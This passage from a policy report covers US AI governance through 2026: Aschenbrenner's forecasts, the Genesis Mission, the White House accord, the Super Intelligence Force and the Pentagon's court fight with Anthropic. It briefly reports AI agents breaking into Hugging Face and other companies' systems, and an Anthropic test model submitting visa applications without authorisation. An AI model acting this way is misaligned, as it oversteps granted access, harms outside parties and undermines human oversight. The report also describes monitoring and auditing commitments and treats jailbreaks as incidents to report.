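The proposed projects also differ from the Manhattan Project on secrecy. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that a project of this size would use too much electricity to hide from China. Officials could still justify keeping designs and weights secret, but hiding the project's existence would mainly hide it from Americans. Harris and Harris want the government to commit publicly to democratic oversight, partly to win over other countries. That would be difficult to combine with covert operations against Chinese laboratories.

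### Aschenbrenner's forecasts up to December 2026

Aschenbrenner gave dates, so it is possible to check him, although most of his political deadlines run until 2028.

| Forecast made in June 2024 | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI outdoes PhDs at raw problem-solving | 2025 or 2026 | Largely met on tests |
| AI earns big technology companies over $100 billion a year | 2025 or 2026 | Met for the industry, but not clearly for one company |
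| Companies worth $10 trillion | 2025 or 2026 | Not met by May 2026, when Nvidia was worth $5.2 trillion |
| Washington becomes alarmed and debates an AGI Manhattan Project | 2026 or 2027 | Alarm, but more talk of slowing down |
| Laboratories merge and researchers move to a secure site | Late 2026 to 2028 | Not begun |
| Congress appropriates trillions | By 2028 | Not begun |

Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have done best. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Prajan, 2026) quotes a New Yorker profile that credits him with predicting that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the American defence budget by 2027. Dubach, who reviewed evidence up to May 2026, cites GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. A leading model scored 60 per cent when Aschenbrenner was writing, and one scored 94.3 per cent in 2026. Answering exam questions is easier than doing research, but Aschenbrenner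 had predicted progress on this test in particular.

In July 2026, something much like the frightening demonstration he had described happened when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a security test. According to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers then signed an open letter asking the industry to "pace the frontier", and the companies later agreed at the White House to let outside evaluators into their laboratories. The government did not take over any of the companies.

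In 1939 Szilard wanted Roosevelt to support atomic research, whereas the employees who signed the 2026 letter wanted AI research to slow down. Aschenbrenner was right that researchers' alarm would reach Washington, but so far he has been wrong about what they would ask for.

He had also expected the discovery of Chinese spies to push Congress towards a secure national project. In November 2026 the government instead set up a Justice Department unit to stop foreign actors and fraudsters from compromising or misusing American AI, Novak reports in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*. Dubach argues that China mostly caught up through published papers and reverse engineering, not stolen weights. Harris and Harris, however, had heard from laboratory insiders that states were regularly stealing weights. It is hard to judge between them because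 a successful theft might never become public.

No coalition of democracies has formed. Dubach points out that in May 2025 the Trump administration scrapped a rule limiting chip exports, and in December it announced that Nvidia could sell advanced chips to China in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. The administration also approved the sale of 70,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Aschenbrenner had suggested that no one would have done the Manhattan Project in the Emirates.

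Dubach's explanation is that computing power and electricity use follow steady trends, while elections and alliances do not. That is plausible, but private money probably mattered too. Aschenbrenner thought Congress would have to pay for the computers, but investors paid first. A government project could still begin before the end of 2028, so his main forecast remains open.

Some people who now want the state to take control have very different aims from Aschenbrenner, who wanted the AI companies to join the security state. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls on the American left to nationalise the companies, which he describes as a dangerous business embedding itself in the security state. Common Dreams reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

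Aschenbrenner now has a large financial interest in whether the government takes control of AGI development. He founded an investment fund, also called Situational Awareness, which lost 67 per cent of its value in July 2026 compared with its June peak. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that one of the fund's largest investments is in Anthropic and that he is married to the chief of staff of Anthropic's chief executive. Government control could raise or destroy the value of that investment.

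Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion* (2026) summarises the new forecasts he sent his investors on 24 November 2026. He expects three years' worth of technological progress in 2027, and he expects Anthropic's model Claude to automate 95 per cent of the company's research by November 2027. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26 per cent of its AI research and development. He also wrote that "a civilization of alien geniuses" would arrive by 2028 unless regulators banned it. In 2024 he had expected the government to be building superintelligence by 2028.

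## The Genesis Mission of 2025

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, which created the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy effort to speed up scientific research with AI. Its founders compare it with the Manhattan Project, but its goal is not to build superintelligence. The order does not mention AGI, specify a single product to build, or put a military officer in charge.

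An executive order directs federal agencies in using powers and money they already have. It cannot provide money that Congress has not appropriated, and a later president can revoke it. Agencies must carry out the Genesis Mission order "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the mission had to start from existing budgets.

### Purpose and leadership

The order states that the Energy Department and its national laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project, and they are Genesis's most literal inheritance from it. Their new task is to use federal scientific data to train scientific foundation models, which are large AI models that researchers can adapt to many uses. AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, would then help test hypotheses and run experiments.

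The goal that officials mention most often, doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, is not in the order. The Department of Energy promised it in *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026), the mission's director, Darío Gil, applies the goal to the full $1 trillion that the country spends on research and development each year. Companies carry out nearly 70 per cent of that research, so most of it is outside his control.

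It would also be hard to show that the goal had been reached, because scientific productivity has no agreed measure. Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, reports the measures Gil offered a House committee: computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, how well the models solve problems, and whether scientists use them. These would show whether the tools worked well and were used, but not whether they led to more discoveries.

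The order divides leadership of the mission between Energy Secretary Chris Wright and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Wright is responsible for carrying it out within his department and gave the daily work to Gil, a former head of research at IBM. Kratsios provides "general leadership", which includes coordinating other agencies and issuing guidance to them. Official announcements differ on who is in charge. The department's launch release called the mission "led by the Department of Energy", while the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) called it "led by the White House".

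Gil has much less authority than Groves had. The Office of Science, which reports to him, oversees only ten of his department's 17 national laboratories. Three belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains nuclear weapons, and four other offices have one each. In *Testimony of the Honorable Dr. Darío Gil*, Gil (2025) told Congress that all 17 laboratory directors met weekly about Genesis. Agencies outside the department take part within their own legal missions, so he has to persuade them.

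### The platform and who may use it

The order's third section directs Wright to build the American Science and Security Platform. It would combine supercomputers and cloud computing with AI models, simulation tools, scientific data and robotic laboratories. A researcher could use a model to suggest a new material, have a robot make and test it, and use the results to improve the model. Gil wants each such cycle to run faster than the last.

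The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) announced the platform's main parts in December. The American Science Cloud would store and distribute models and data. The Transformational AI Models Consortium, led by Argonne National Laboratory, would build "self-improving AI models" for science and engineering. Zhang reports that, under the law that provided $150 million for such models, the department was expected to work towards them mainly by cleaning and preparing scientific data. The phrase "self-improving" therefore may not indicate a route to AGI, though many forecasts of superintelligence depend on AI improving itself.

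The rules on access are closer to the Manhattan Project. Wright has to apply classification, export-control and cybersecurity rules to outside users and set the "highest standards of vetting" for anyone who wants access. At a House hearing on 10 December 2025, MeriTalk reported, Gil said the department would build many models for separate fields. He said it might share models trained only on public data, but would not let private companies have models that incorporated classified information.

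This is compartmentalization applied to AI. The department intends to guard each model as carefully as its data, because anyone who can question a model may be able to extract what it learned in training. A model trained on only one field's data will be worse at finding connections with other fields, a problem that may be similar to the one that led Oppenheimer to insist on open discussion at Los Alamos.

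The order's security rules cover who can access the platform and contain little about harm the AI itself might cause. Under the closest provision, Wright is to review which laboratories and factories could let AI direct their robots, and what technical and operational standards this would require. The order does not specify who could halt an AI-directed experiment.

The mission is also more open to foreigners than its vetting rules might suggest. The order directs Kratsios to look for ways to work with other countries, and in June 2026 the department and two Japanese ministries launched a $1 billion research effort, according to Potomac Officers Club (2026). Joint teams will work on subjects including fusion, quantum computing and robotic laboratories.

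### Deadlines and the July 2026 demonstration

The order gives Wright a series of deadlines, counted from the day Trump signed it.

| Deadline | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 scientific and technological challenges |
| 90 days | 22 February 2026 | Identify the available computing, storage and networks, including those of companies |
| 120 days | 24 March 2026 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more securely |
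| 240 days | 22 July 2026 | Review robotic laboratories and factories |
| 270 days | 21 August 2026 | Seek to show the platform working on at least one challenge |
| 1 year | 24 November 2026 | Report to the president, and every year afterwards |

The department published 26 challenges on 12 February 2026, AIP reported. They ranged from fusion power and particle accelerators to predicting water supplies and digitising old nuclear records. By July, when other agencies had joined, there were 33. One of the added challenges would use AI to speed up the design, testing and certification of parts for nuclear and conventional weapons, a return to the laboratories' original work.

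The think tank IFP objected to the number of challenges. "The Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26," it wrote in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*. It also thought the department should choose between solving particular problems and building a general platform for scientists, which it saw as different jobs. Some of the challenges have targets that outsiders could check. One aims to halve the time it takes to bring a nuclear reactor into service and cut operating costs by more than half. IFP wanted a few goals of that kind, though it expected members of Congress to resist if the laboratories in their states lost out.

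Gil and the laboratory directors have declined to judge Genesis by a single achievement. A spread of projects suits research because it is hard to predict which idea will work. Operation Warp Speed also backed several vaccines, but they all had the same purpose, so one success was enough. If Genesis improves particle accelerators but fails at fusion, some people could call it a success and others a failure.

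The department showed the platform at a summit in Washington on 22 July 2026, a month before the deadline. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes a pre-recorded video that was shown after several delays and disappointed some of the audience. In the video, a user signs in once, picks an AI model and starts work without waiting for a purchase to go through. Users can also connect the models to simulation software and the laboratories' data.

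It is debatable whether this met the deadline. The order asked for an "initial operating capability" on at least one challenge, but FedScoop mostly describes how people would access the tools, not a scientific problem the tools had helped solve. One laboratory director said he looked forward to using the platform "as it emerges". But the order told Wright only to "seek to" demonstrate that capability, which leaves room for a partial result.

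### What the companies give and get

Under the order, Wright must find partners with advanced AI, data or computing, write standard agreements with them, and set policies on who owns, licenses and sells the resulting inventions, including any that come from experiments directed by AI. The order does not set the terms itself. By November 2026, according to MeriTalk, teams usually kept their inventions and the government got the right to use them. These terms are more generous than those of DuPont's wartime contract, under which the company gave up its patents.

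The day after Trump signed the order, the mission's website named Amazon's cloud business, AMD, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Anthropic among its collaborators, according to Hill Heat's *Review of the Department of Energy Re-organization* (2025). At least 24 organisations later signed memorandums of understanding, which usually record intentions without binding either side. The Department of Energy then created a Genesis Mission Consortium, whose members are expected to contribute computing power, access to AI models or expertise in return for access to the department's data, specialists and equipment. The consortium had about 40 outside members in July 2026 and about 70 by November.

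Some companies are more deeply involved. AMD and HPE are developing a supercomputer called Discovery with Oak Ridge, and Nvidia and Oracle are working with Argonne on another, Solstice. OpenAI has put one of its models on the NNSA's classified systems.

At the December hearing, Democrats Bill Foster and April McClain Delaney urged Gil not to rely on a select group of companies, and he agreed. A larger consortium only partly solves this problem, because few of its members can supply a frontier model. In the Manhattan Project, the government owned the plants that DuPont and Union Carbide ran, so it could have replaced the operators. AI companies own the models that Genesis researchers use, and could change or withdraw them. The department can still choose among several suppliers, but it would lose that advantage if the laboratories merged, as Aschenbrenner expects.

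IFP thought partnership was the right approach, since companies already led in computing, talent and money. It wanted public scientists to learn from the companies, and warned against simply handing over funds, data or expertise. It also suggested that the Department of Energy could make any new model it trained open for anyone to download and adapt. In August 2026, the department invited applications for a Genesis Open Models Initiative, according to its *The Genesis Mission* (2025, since updated). Good open models would make the mission less dependent on its partners.

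### The projects chosen in July 2026

In March 2026 the department invited teams to propose projects, and on 22 July it announced that it had chosen 278. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) breaks them down by who leads them:

- universities: 168
- national laboratories: 87
- companies: 19
- nonprofit organisations: 4

The largest award, $60 million over three years, went to a project to speed up the building of nuclear reactors and make them cheaper to run. Idaho National Laboratory leads it, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026). By then the department had allocated about $250 million. If that total includes the reactor project, the other 277 projects average less than $700,000 each. The department said it could still cancel a selection before paying any money.

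Gil said in November that the department had received more than 5,000 proposals and that the portfolio had grown to 297 projects. That means it accepted about 6 per cent. Black Engineer's *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission* (2026), which summarises his anniversary letter to colleagues, reports 369 participating institutions across all 50 states.

Researchers propose the work and reviewers choose among the proposals, which is a normal way to fund science and much closer to Nixon's cancer programme than to the Manhattan Project. Gil told FedScoop (*Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, 2026) that the department was asking physicists to consider what AI could do for physics, not telling them that AI was the most important thing in the world.

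### Where the money comes from

The figures for Genesis count different things and overlap, so they cannot be added together.

| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $265 million | AI money for the Energy Department in the July 2025 budget law, $115 million of it for the NNSA | Zhang |
| Over $320 million | First awards, December 2025 | Department of Energy |
| $293 million | Money set aside for the research teams, including the $250 million allocated by July 2026 | FedScoop |
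| Over $5 billion | Commitments by more than 15 federal agencies, July 2026 | White House |

The money for the December awards came partly from the budget law and partly from the department's ordinary funds. Zhang found that the department had opened some of the competitions in 2024, before Trump took office, so some of the work renamed as Genesis would have happened anyway.

The $5 billion is harder to assess because the announcement did not break it down by agency. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the Defense Department planned to commit over $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the year after. The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, announced more than $400 million for 20 test beds and $100 million for datasets. These sums come to about $2 billion. If they are all part of the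 $5 billion, the military provides at least 30 per cent of the mission's money, although no military officer runs it.

Even the full $5 billion is less than a fifth of what the Manhattan Project cost in 2025 money, and less than 1 per cent of the four largest technology companies' planned investment for 2026. It would be far too little to compete with the frontier developers in building AGI, but it may be enough to help scientists use the systems those developers build.

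Companies and other partners have also made commitments, which the Department of Energy (2026) valued at more than $800 million in July. The total had reached $2.5 billion by November, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Much of this is computing time and access to AI models, so its value depends on how the companies price their own services.

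### Congress and the budget

At the December 2025 hearing, Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, said that Genesis could double the productivity of American research, but pointed out that the administration had ended or frozen billions of dollars in energy and research projects and dismissed leading scientists. Trump had proposed cutting the Office of Science, the centre of the mission, by 7 per cent. Congress largely rejected his science cuts, and the office received $8.4 billion for fiscal year 2026, according to Eos' *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (2026).

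Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, complained that data centres had raised his energy bill. Gil replied that the department was working to revive nuclear power and planning for fusion power plants in the early 2030s. These efforts would not help Virginians for some years.

Supporters in Congress accepted the historical comparison and went further. *Letter to Secretary Wright in Support of the Genesis Mission* (2026), from Rep. Wittman's office, states that the mission "goes well beyond the Manhattan Project and Apollo missions". But when the White House asked for $1.2 billion for fiscal year 2027 for a new Energy Department office for AI and quantum computing, which would support Genesis and build supercomputers, both chambers refused to fund the office.

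They did offer smaller amounts. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $125 million more for the Office of Science and listed Genesis among the work the money would support. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies* criticised the same bill for cutting non-defence programmes by more than $1.8 billion. In November the Senate committee's draft capped Genesis work in three of the department's offices at about $467.8 million. The two chambers had not agreed on a final bill by the end of that month, and temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December. "We are limited by funding," Gil told FedScoop.

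These disputes show that Congress knows much more about Genesis than it did about the bomb, which congressional leaders funded in 1944 without telling most of their colleagues. Members questioned the director of Genesis in public in December 2025, and in 2026 both chambers turned down the largest request. That gives Congress real power over the size of a mission it did not create.

Congress has done less to establish the mission in law. On 2 December 2025 Representative Mike Kennedy of Utah introduced the *GENESIS Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), whose only operative clause would give Trump's order the force of law. The bill went to the House science committee and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027. It would make the mission harder for a later president to abolish, but would not add money or a duty to report to Congress.

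### The yearly report

The order requires Wright to report to the president on the platform, its users, the scientific results, the partnerships with companies and any new powers the mission needs. The report goes through Kratsios and the White House budget director. Kratsios, who helps lead the mission, therefore receives the assessment before the president does. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, by contrast, required the commission to keep a committee of Congress fully informed.

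Congress can still ask for its own reports, and IFP advised it to do so when it approves the mission's funding. Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA* notes that Trump had directed federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests for information and to work with the White House on those requests. Contractors run most of the national laboratories, so the directive could make it harder for legislators to learn about Genesis.

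Wright's first report to the president was due on 24 November 2026, and no public copy had appeared by early December. Gil's anniversary letter to the scientific community gave figures for projects and partners, but it does not replace the report. Wright may have delivered the report privately, since the order does not require anyone to publish it or send it to Congress.

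## The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force of 2026

The Genesis Mission organises government scientists who use AI, but it gives the president no say over how private companies train their models. In 2026 Trump dealt with the companies separately, through voluntary promises and a task force to follow up on them. His administration also tried to punish one of them, Anthropic, and the courts had to decide the limits of its power to do so.

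### The accord of 29 September

In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 4 August officials met the largest AI companies to clear up confusion about the rules. Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that the government was not publishing its framework and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this.

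By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of new models. Trump blamed "negative forces" for such worries, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). But on 29 September he hosted a lunch at the White House for nearly two dozen technology leaders and signed a one-page agreement with six of them.

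Trump posted the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on his own social media platform. The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei and Elon Musk of xAI, as Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists them. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promised to:

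- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop them from hacking into systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and fixing any faults;
- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive reports from the team and the auditor, and to make sure the company deals with the problems they find.

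These promises resemble the financial audits of listed companies, but no law backs them. A company's financial auditor works to common standards, and regulators can punish the company for false accounts. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord has no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The companies will work out the standards among themselves at regular meetings. Crowell & Moring thinks these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

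*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump has called it "morally binding". The signatories accepted that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but set no date for doing so. None of the four promises requires a company to show an auditor's report to the government or the public, or to hold back a model that fails.

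A broken promise might still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and it has done so when firms broke public promises about privacy. Nobody has tested whether breaking a safety pledge signed at the White House would count as deception. Some states have gone further than the accord, including Illinois, which requires safety audits by law.

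### The December deadlines

On 3 December, members of Trump's AI task force met the accord's signatories to discuss how to carry it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates from the White House's statement. SpaceX represented Musk's AI business.

| Promise | Next step | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for putting them in place | 31 December 2026 |
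| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form it | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to have it meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These steps come in an odd order. The auditors could start work a month before the companies have any minimum standards to audit against, and the board committees may review compliance on the day the standards are due. Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Still, outsiders can check whether a company has named an auditor by a certain day, whereas they could check little in the September text.

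The same statement addressed the risk from AI companies' recent discoveries that bear on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. Officials and companies repeated the government's view that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, also on social media. He told it to coordinate the government's effort to keep America ahead in AI and the government's contacts with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

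Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. He used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees company accounts. He leads the force with Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

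The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. Gold (2026) first reported this in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, based on an announcement the White House shared with her outlet, Semafor. The White House does not appear to have published the charter, and it has not disclosed a budget for the Force or any legal powers beyond those its members already hold.

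The charter gives the Force 120 days, until around 12 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. The Force has asked the president's science advisers for a separate study of three kinds of risk: cyberattacks and damage to critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". The members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg.

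*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the leaders divided the work. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. Michael is building a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules). The system would fill one gap in the accord by letting officials hear about some failures directly instead of relying on a company's board.

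The Force's first case concerned a test model at Anthropic that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". They did not say what they would do if a company ignored the warning.

Their leverage comes from their other jobs. Ferguson's agency, the FTC, can investigate companies and take them to court, and Michael's department is a large customer. The drawback is that Congress set up the FTC as an independent commission, and its chairman now sits on a body that reports to the president. A company under FTC investigation could reasonably wonder whether its behaviour towards the Force would affect the outcome.

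Clayton has far less authority over AI companies than Groves had over his contractors. He cannot order a company to stop training a model, and he cannot inspect a company unless it agrees or another law applies.

### What the steel seizure case allows

Trump could try to go further by executive order. Truman tried something similar with the steel industry in 1952, during the Korean War. Hours before a national steel strike was due to begin, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's mills, arguing that a stoppage would endanger the troops. The company presidents stayed on to run the mills for the government. The companies sued, and on 2 June 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

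Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that Truman needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had neither. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it. Being commander in chief did not let Truman take private property to keep factories running. He gave the mills back, and the workers then struck for more than seven weeks.

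Judges today rely mostly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who distinguished three situations:

1. The president acts with Congress's authorisation. His power is then at its greatest, and courts will rarely stop him.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the result depends on events more than on legal theory.
3. The president acts against the will of Congress. His power is then "at its lowest ebb", and he can rely only on what the Constitution gives him alone.

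Priority orders under the Defense Production Act belong in the first group, but a decree taking over OpenAI or its data centres would not. The government could argue that such a decree belongs in the second group, because Congress has never voted on seizing an AI company. But the 1950 Act originally let presidents requisition some kinds of property, and Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A court could take the lapse to mean that Congress does not want presidents to have that power.

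The president's power to make a company build a different model is less clear. Under the priority rules for industrial goods, a supplier may turn down an order for something it does not supply. A company could argue that a version of its model without safety limits is a new product, and the government could answer that it is the same product with different settings. No court has settled the question, and the Pentagon used a different law in its dispute with Anthropic.

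### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. It prohibited the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which Trump's administration calls the Department of War, demanded permission for "all lawful use", and Anthropic refused. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) begins with this dispute.

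On 27 February 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would cut off Anthropic. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists three measures taken then and on 3 March. Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including work unrelated to the military.

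The Pentagon chose to invoke a rarely used security law rather than let the contract end in the usual way, as the Yale Journal on Regulation observed. Hegseth signed a formal determination on 3 March, but Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in its brief that it did not receive a copy until 19 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

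Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The judges disagreed about the result mainly because the laws are worded differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the risk is | Sabotage or subversion | Sabotage, or "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation |
| Court | Federal district court, northern California | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
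| Early ruling | Blocked the government's action on 26 March | Declined on 8 April to pause it |
| Main ruling | Against the government, 27 August | For the government by 2 to 1, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin called the government's record "slim" and found that a supplier that openly enforces its contract's limits is not an adversary planning sabotage. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which would make little sense if it feared sabotage. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)).

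The appeals court in Washington was more deferential from the start. When it declined to pause the designation in April, the judges weighed the harm to one company against "judicial management of how, and through whom" the military obtains AI during a conflict, MeriTalk reported. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), and promised to review the case quickly.

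In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic had manipulated Claude, in the ordinary sense of the word, by training it to refuse certain tasks. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes both passages. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think Congress had meant to let the government blacklist a company for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to a news report reposted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

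The majority's reading could cover any frontier developer, because all of them train their models to refuse some requests and so might count as manipulating their own products. The law also requires the secretary to find that the step is necessary for national security and that nothing less intrusive is reasonably available. But a court that defers to him on those questions leaves him wide discretion.

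Both rulings stood at the end of September. The Pentagon could remove Claude and keep contractors from using it in defence work, but the appeals court had not approved a government-wide ban. Anthropic said it was considering whether to seek further review.

Neither court made Anthropic change its model. Truman had tried to take the steel companies' property, while the Pentagon was deciding what to buy and what its contractors could use, and governments have much more freedom in those decisions. The appeals court also found that Congress had authorised the Pentagon's action, as in Jackson's first situation, but Lin found that it had not.

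The Pentagon could manage without Anthropic partly because it had other suppliers. In May it announced agreements with eight other AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

In June, a Trump memorandum called for closer partnerships between the national security agencies and AI companies, and for better protection of frontier models and data centres against foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

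Amodei signed the White House accord four days after losing in the appeals court. Nobody has shown that the administration threatened the six signatories, but they all knew what had happened to a company that refused the administration. That makes it harder to tell how voluntary their promises were.

### Public ownership

Some people, including Spencer Ackerman, would go further and have the government own the AI companies. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues against nationalisation.

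The Anthropic dispute is awkward for Ackerman's side. The company had ruled out mass surveillance, and the government wanted that limit removed. If the state had owned Anthropic, no separate owner could have refused. A supporter of nationalisation could fairly reply that voters never chose Amodei and that elected officials should decide which lawful uses to allow, but secrecy would weaken that argument, as it weakens Aschenbrenner's case for state direction.

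Under the steel case, nationalisation would also need an act of Congress. It would cost a great deal of money too, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes. The confiscation in Ackerman's title, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, would conflict with that requirement.

Buying a minority share is easier. In 2025 the government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in return for grants it had already promised. A shareholder with a tenth of a company cannot direct its research, so a stake of that size would give the government a share of the profits but little control over the technology.

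The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet released in June, said the government should "partner with innovators – not stifle them" and did not pick winners and losers. Three months earlier, the administration had tried to ban one of the leading AI companies from all federal work.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a federal AI department, which could regulate companies without owning them. Unlike the Force, it would be created by Congress, its head would need Senate approval, and members would vote on its budget.

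### What the new Congress can do

Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, about six weeks before the Force's report is due. Their committees will be able to demand documents and call witnesses. Clayton, Ferguson, Michael and Kupor all hold posts in agencies that Congress funds, so they will find it hard to refuse to appear. Wiles will find it easier to refuse, because presidents of both parties have resisted letting their closest advisers testify.

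Passing laws will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of each house. The likeliest candidate may be something like the FRONTIER Act, which Congress was considering in October. Much like the accord, it would require companies to manage risks internally and undergo independent evaluation. The accord's six signatories have said that such steps might one day become law. The bill's sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. They would have some public support, since a Quinnipiac University poll found that 71 per cent of Americans preferred stricter limits on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*.

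Spending bills give Congress more leverage, because the government needs them to stay open. Members could forbid agencies to spend money on the Force, or make funding conditional on regular reports to a committee. Trump would then have to accept the condition or veto the whole bill.

Congress also keeps control of the legal terminology. Trump's renaming order of 29 September defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever existing law defines as artificial intelligence. He asked for a draft of a new statutory definition within 60 days, but the new definition will have no legal force unless Congress passes it.

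The new majority's most effective response to the accord's secrecy would not require a new law. A committee with subpoena power could ask the six companies for the auditors' reports, which the companies have promised to show only to their own boards.

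## Apollo, CERN and DARPA as other models

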